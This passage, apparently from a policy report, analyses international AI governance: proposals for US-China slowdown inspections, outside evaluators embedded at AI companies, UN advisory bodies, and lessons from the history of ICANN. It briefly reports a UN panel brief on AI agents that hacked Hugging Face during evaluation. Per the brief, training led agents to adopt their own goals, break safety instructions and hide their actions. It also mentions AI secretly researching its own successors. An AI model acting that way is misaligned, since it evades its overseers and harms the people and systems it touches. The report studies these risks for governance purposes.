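Several groups think the United States and China could reach that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be lethal if developers build it too soon, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes another plan, for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries that might spread the path to superintelligence over a decade.

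*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, by Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, addresses the problem of inspection most directly. Choussat and Khoja propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they would question staff and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would also examine the jobs that use the most compute to see whether AI was doing forbidden research on its own successors. They would take the place of monitoring devices that protect states' secrets. Sceptics often assume that states would accept only such devices, and that the devices are years away.

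To find hidden projects, the inspectors would add up the chips that the few manufacturers had made and sold, and subtract those at declared sites. They would also check satellite images and electricity use.

The plan needs no new technology, and it makes cheating at a known company much harder. Its explanation of why a state would agree is less convincing. Choussat and Khoja say inspectors would learn little that spies cannot already steal, but a government that loses some secrets to spies still has reason to protect the rest. They suggest that if a state refused, its rival could restrict chip supplies or sabotage its training runs. Those threats would give *F* a real value even against a great power, but carrying them out could start the spiral of retaliation that Choussat and Khoja list among the dangers of an uncontrolled race.

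They call a slowdown a question of political will, and IGP also thinks political will is the difficulty. IGP allows that research on verification might help. The two sides disagree mainly about whether fear of AI could ever become strong enough to change what governments want. Since the two countries would inspect each other, success would not require a global agency.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

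Until late 2026, there was little evidence of how in-depth inspection of an AI company would work. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release and because much depends on the company's own monitoring.

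On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. Six people received company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI also kept the right to redact confidential information and can ask for publication to be delayed.

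These arrangements suggest that AI developers will sometimes expose their work. METR used inside access to measure Anthropic's acceleration, without needing to monitor the world's computers.

But the companies chose their inspectors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges objected to the plan in September because Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time, and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

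A company's consent is also very different from a state's. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted organisations they already knew, and neither had to open its files to a rival government. Their example makes inspection look more practical, but it gives little reason to think that the United States and China would admit each other's inspectors.

### Agencies that only assess or set standards

IGP was arguing against a pause, and most of its argument does not apply to a less demanding agency. A scientific panel that reviews published evidence does not require states to give up an advantage, so they gain nothing by cheating. Afina and Lewis recommend such a panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, even though they think IAEA-style safeguards would fail.

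States' incentives to comply vary more with standards. Some standards, such as a common format for test results, are useful to everyone who adopts them, and a country that ignored one would mainly inconvenience its own companies. AI Frontiers favours bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization for this sort of work. But if a standard made developers delay a powerful model, a state could gain by letting its own companies ignore it. The incentives would then resemble those of a pause, though with less at stake.

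Incident reporting falls somewhere in between. Every developer benefits from hearing about others' accidents, but its own reports may reveal weaknesses to competitors. IGP concluded from cyberattacks that states are unlikely to join an institution that requires them to share data and perhaps lose a competitive advantage. This reluctance would apply to compulsory reports of serious incidents, but much less to a scheme that let companies remove sensitive details first.

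## Why does the project distrust United Nations bodies for AI?

The Internet Governance Project was formed in 2004 to support participation in a UN summit, and in June 2025 it called for the summit process to end. In between, governments tried several times to gain authority over the internet's names and addresses. Mueller tells much of this history in *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (MIT Press, May 2025), and he applies its lessons to AI.

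### The World Summit on the Information Society

The summit met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Many governments were unhappy that ICANN was making policy for the global internet under the sole supervision of the United States. They argued that only sovereign states had the right to make such public policy. The Geneva meeting ended without agreement on the question, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*.

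The Tunis summit ended in a compromise. Governments accepted a definition of internet governance that included companies and civil society, but it assigned each group a separate role and put states in charge of "international Internet public policy issues". ICANN continued to operate as before, and the summit led to the Internet Governance Forum, a regular meeting where all these groups can debate policy but cannot make it.

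Mueller thinks the compromise hid the conflict instead of settling it. The Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20* (2025) says that nobody could keep the roles separate in practice, because engineers and companies were already making public policy for domain names. States kept asking for a role of their own, under the vague label "enhanced cooperation", and a UN working group on the subject met from 2016 to 2018 without achieving anything. IGP also calls the summit's Digital Solidarity Fund an "abject failure" at connecting Africa. It credits commercial and other non-governmental efforts with at least ninety percent of the development the summit called for, but gives no source for that figure.

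In December 2025 the UN extended the summit process for ten years and made the forum permanent. Some members of the G77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates alongside China, had wanted a separate forum for governments only. They got a governmental track inside the existing forum, which IGP described as "not a bad idea, if it works as intended". *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), from the German domain registry DENIC, notes that several governments had pressed since 2005 for an intergovernmental internet organisation with a mandate to negotiate, and had failed every time. Those twenty years of failure suggest that the UN is a weak tool for states that want to control the internet, and give no sign that it was ever close to taking over.

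### The 2012 treaty dispute

At the end of 2012, the members of the International Telecommunication Union met in Dubai to revise a treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more authority over the internet. The United States, Japan and European countries resisted, and dozens of states refused to sign the revised treaty.

In an interview about his book for *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Mueller said that other governments spent the Dubai conference "beating the US over the head" with the contradiction that Washington told them to keep their hands off the internet while supervising ICANN itself. He concludes that the dispute helped persuade the US government to give up its special power over ICANN. Opponents of UN involvement usually remember the conference as a narrow escape,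 but Mueller said that American policymakers had always been "very susceptible" to claims that the International Telecommunication Union, Russia or China was about to take over the internet.

### The end of US control of ICANN

The US government planned in 1998 to give up control of ICANN by September 2000, but this took sixteen years longer. ICANN's early years were so chaotic that in 2002 its president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. The organisation held elections for some board seats, isolated the critics who won, and then abolished the elections.

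Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013 made US control harder to defend. In early 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand over its role to the "global Internet community", on condition that ICANN first became properly accountable. That April, Brazil hosted a conference called NETmundial, where governments, businesses and civil society took turns speaking at separate microphones. Mueller calls it the peak of multistakeholder governance. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents in Washington said the Obama administration was surrendering the internet to Russia and China, but the transfer went ahead in October 2016.

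Many governments had wanted to take America's place, but they remained advisers to ICANN, a private corporation. Mueller calls this a "moderately happy ending", according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. He cites ICANN's refusal to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine as proof of its neutrality. He also acknowledges that ICANN makes policy slowly and that doubts about accountability arose when the owner of the .org registry tried to sell it.

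Mueller thinks that people outside government can run a global institution, and that it may work better because governments do not control it. His concern extends beyond the UN, and by 2024 the incursions on ICANN that troubled him most came from regulators in the United States and the European Union.

### What the UN has done about AI

The 39 members of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI) came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and served in a personal capacity. In their December 2023 interim report, they proposed five guiding principles and seven functions that international institutions might perform, from assessing where AI was heading to holding states and companies to agreed norms. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* quotes their complaint that governance in many places can amount to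 "self-policing" by those who develop and use AI.

The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel on AI
2. A regular policy dialogue on AI governance
3. An exchange where standards bodies could compare and coordinate their work
4. A network of centres to train officials and researchers
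5. A global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and expertise
6. A common framework for governing the data that AI systems use
7. A small AI office within the UN Secretariat

None of these would give the UN authority over a company or a government. The report discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one. It said states might have to consider a stronger institution, with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

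The Global Digital Compact included the panel and the dialogue, and the General Assembly set them up through a resolution in August 2025. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, member states also used the compact to ask the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways to fund AI training and capacity in poorer countries, and to propose a UN office for digital cooperation.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and first met in March 2026. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covered seven areas, including the economy, security and child safety, and warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI is clear.

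The panel's first thematic brief, on that summer's hack of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, was much more pointed. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they do. The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, and it discussed what more capable agents might do separately from the incident itself. The panel, which has no power to make a company change anything, published this criticism less than seven months after its first meeting.

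The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum for governments and others, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The two co-chairs later identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The first was that AI holds great promise and has wide-ranging implications, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Probably no government would dispute that. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, so the session left open the main question about an agency.

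### Mueller's verdict on the UN and AI

The Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024) is the text of a speech Mueller gave in The Hague on 4 June 2024, between HLAB-AI's two reports. He said he laughed when he saw the UN, the OECD or groups of experts call for "global governance of artificial intelligence", because they had no leverage. He argued that the interests involved, especially in national security, were too far apart for everyone to accept one institution or one set of rules.

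He was blunter in the May 2025 interview, telling Hendrix that the UN "is not relevant and never really has been relevant" to the main debates on digital policy. He said it was trying to "manufacture some kind of relevance" with the Global Digital Compact and its AI initiatives. In his view, the UN would become relevant only if powerful states decided to use it for a treaty or a regulatory institution, and he saw no sign that they would.

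Mueller does not name HLAB-AI in either remark, so it is an inference that he would dismiss its recommendations too. The inference is fairly safe for a body with enforcement powers, but weaker for the scientific panel, which only publishes reports and did not yet exist when he spoke.

Mueller's two claims about the UN are in some tension, since there is little to fear from states using it to take control of digital technology if it is irrelevant. His condition about powerful states partly reconciles them, because a weak UN could become strong if Washington and Beijing wanted that. IGP also sees harm in the meantime. Its *Should WSIS End?* (2025) argues that putting UN processes at the centre of internet governance favours states, and may give the public the impression that non-governmental institutions need states' permission to exist.

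Unlike the project, CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic affairs, fears the UN's strength. CEPA's *UN Attempts AI Power Grab* complained that HLAB-AI's core proposals appeared in a draft of the compact while the advisers were still debating them, and compared the plans to the Dubai meeting. Concern about the negotiations had some basis, since China and the G77 proposed amendments that would have given governments a "leading role" in decisions about the internet, as Devex's *Who will control the internet?* reported. But the final text, from which Russia dissociated itself, made human rights law a core principle, and CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China* counted that as a Western victory.

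*The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024) responds to a leaked HLAB-AI report. Kerry, a fellow at Brookings, thought that networks of governments and experts were already producing unprecedented cooperation on AI, and that the UN should help countries gain access to the technology instead of building a superstructure over those networks. The US government questioned the need for new UN institutions for AI in a confidential paper in April 2024, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. So the administration that rejected a global structure in September 2026 was not the first to be reluctant, which supports Mueller's view of the powerful states.

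### The case for the UN

The networks Kerry praises leave out most of the world. HLAB-AI's final report covered seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Only seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. Guterres made the same point in Geneva when he said the new dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

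IGP could reply that a multistakeholder body can, in principle, admit people from those 118 countries without going through their governments. But Mueller told Hendrix that participation takes time and money, and that specialists and businesses with a commercial stake do most of it. A small country without an AI industry may find it much easier to send a diplomat to the UN than to get dozens of its engineers and campaigners into technical working groups. IGP has no good answer to this, although it can fairly point out that many of the governments concerned do not represent their citizens.

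A seat at the UN does not guarantee influence, either. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could offer poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She began by conceding that the UN is always the sum of its 193 member states.

Defenders of the new bodies can also point out that they only advise. That limit removes most of the danger CEPA described, and the panel can still be useful because governments that distrust each other may accept a common account of the facts. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.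 The brief on Hugging Face is a good start on credibility, but it is still unclear whether governments will act on it.

The dialogue has more potential to grow in the way IGP dislikes. Its second session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before then, its new co-chairs must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to reach common understandings on priorities for AI governance, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The consultations give states a separate negotiating role in a process otherwise open to everyone, much as "enhanced cooperation" was supposed to do for the internet. This comparison is an inference, and the internet precedent suggests that the consultations may well produce very little.

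Janis Karklins, who chaired the preparations for the Tunis summit, draws a friendlier lesson from its history. Replying to the Internet Governance Project (IGP) in a comment under CircleID's *Should WSIS End?*, he agreed that the old quarrels were over but called the Internet Governance Forum a success, citing donors' continued voluntary funding. IGP itself told the UN in July 2025, in *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations*, that the forum was the summit's most significant and enduring achievement. A UN process that began as an attempt to assert state control thus produced something IGP values, which ought to make IGP a little less certain about how the AI dialogue will turn out.

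### Does the internet comparison hold?

ICANN is a global institution whose decisions about top-level domains apply everywhere, and Mueller spent years defending its authority against national governments. He therefore objects to control by states, not to global coordination. For AI, the conclusion of *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* suggests looking at multistakeholder principles, industry self-regulation or new transnational arrangements.

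An AI agency that governments did not run would still need some way to make people cooperate. The internet had an advantage here. Computers find websites through the root zone, a master list of top-level domains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each get 3 if both use the same list. If one sets up a rival list, the same address may lead to different places in the two countries, and each gets only 1. Each country therefore has good reason to keep using the shared list, and nobody has to inspect or punish it. Economists call this shared use a Nash equilibrium, because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In the earlier example of an AI pause, by contrast, a state gained by breaking away alone, going from 3 to 4.

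Mueller's remark about leverage rests on this difference, and he is right about it. Compute may give regulators another kind of leverage, since a few manufacturers could withhold chips, but that is power over unwilling buyers, whereas the root zone works because almost everyone wants it to. Some parts of AI do resemble domain names. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) records a session of the 2025 Internet Governance Forum where Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, mentioned common protocols that let AI agents from different companies work together. Engineers could govern those much as they govern internet standards, but a standards body would have no power over a company that wanted to train a dangerous model.

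Luca Belli, who co-chaired the session, raised another difference. The internet developed on an open, decentralised design, while a handful of companies control the leading AI systems. This makes AI easier to oversee in one respect, because there are fewer organisations to bring together. It also means that AI lacks the broad community of engineers, network operators and users from which ICANN emerged. Mueller would dispute part of this. He told Hendrix that open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, spread because anyone can copy them, whatever a government wants. Both descriptions are accurate for different parts of the industry, though Belli's fits frontier models better for the most part.

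At the same session, Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would ever agree to limit themselves. William Drake, another participant, said that a technology does not need international institutions to govern it just because it exists and has problems. By September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies had asked for a common standards body, though one led by the US, so companies are now at least somewhat willing to accept limits. The companies have not agreed on what global governance should achieve. In Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star*, Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy in technology, blames years of fragmented efforts on the lack of shared objectives.

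No existing body could simply take on the job. Mueller rules out ICANN and the other internet institutions, which lack the expertise and would probably do their present work worse if they tried. He also doubts that private institutions could impose hard rules on AI, and when Hendrix pressed him for an alternative, he said IGP was still working on one. A new institution run by engineers and users would face the difficulties his book describes and, unlike ICANN, would have no root zone to keep its participants together. ICANN took eighteen years from its founding to become independent of the US government, and at that pace an AI body founded in 2026 would become independent in 2044.
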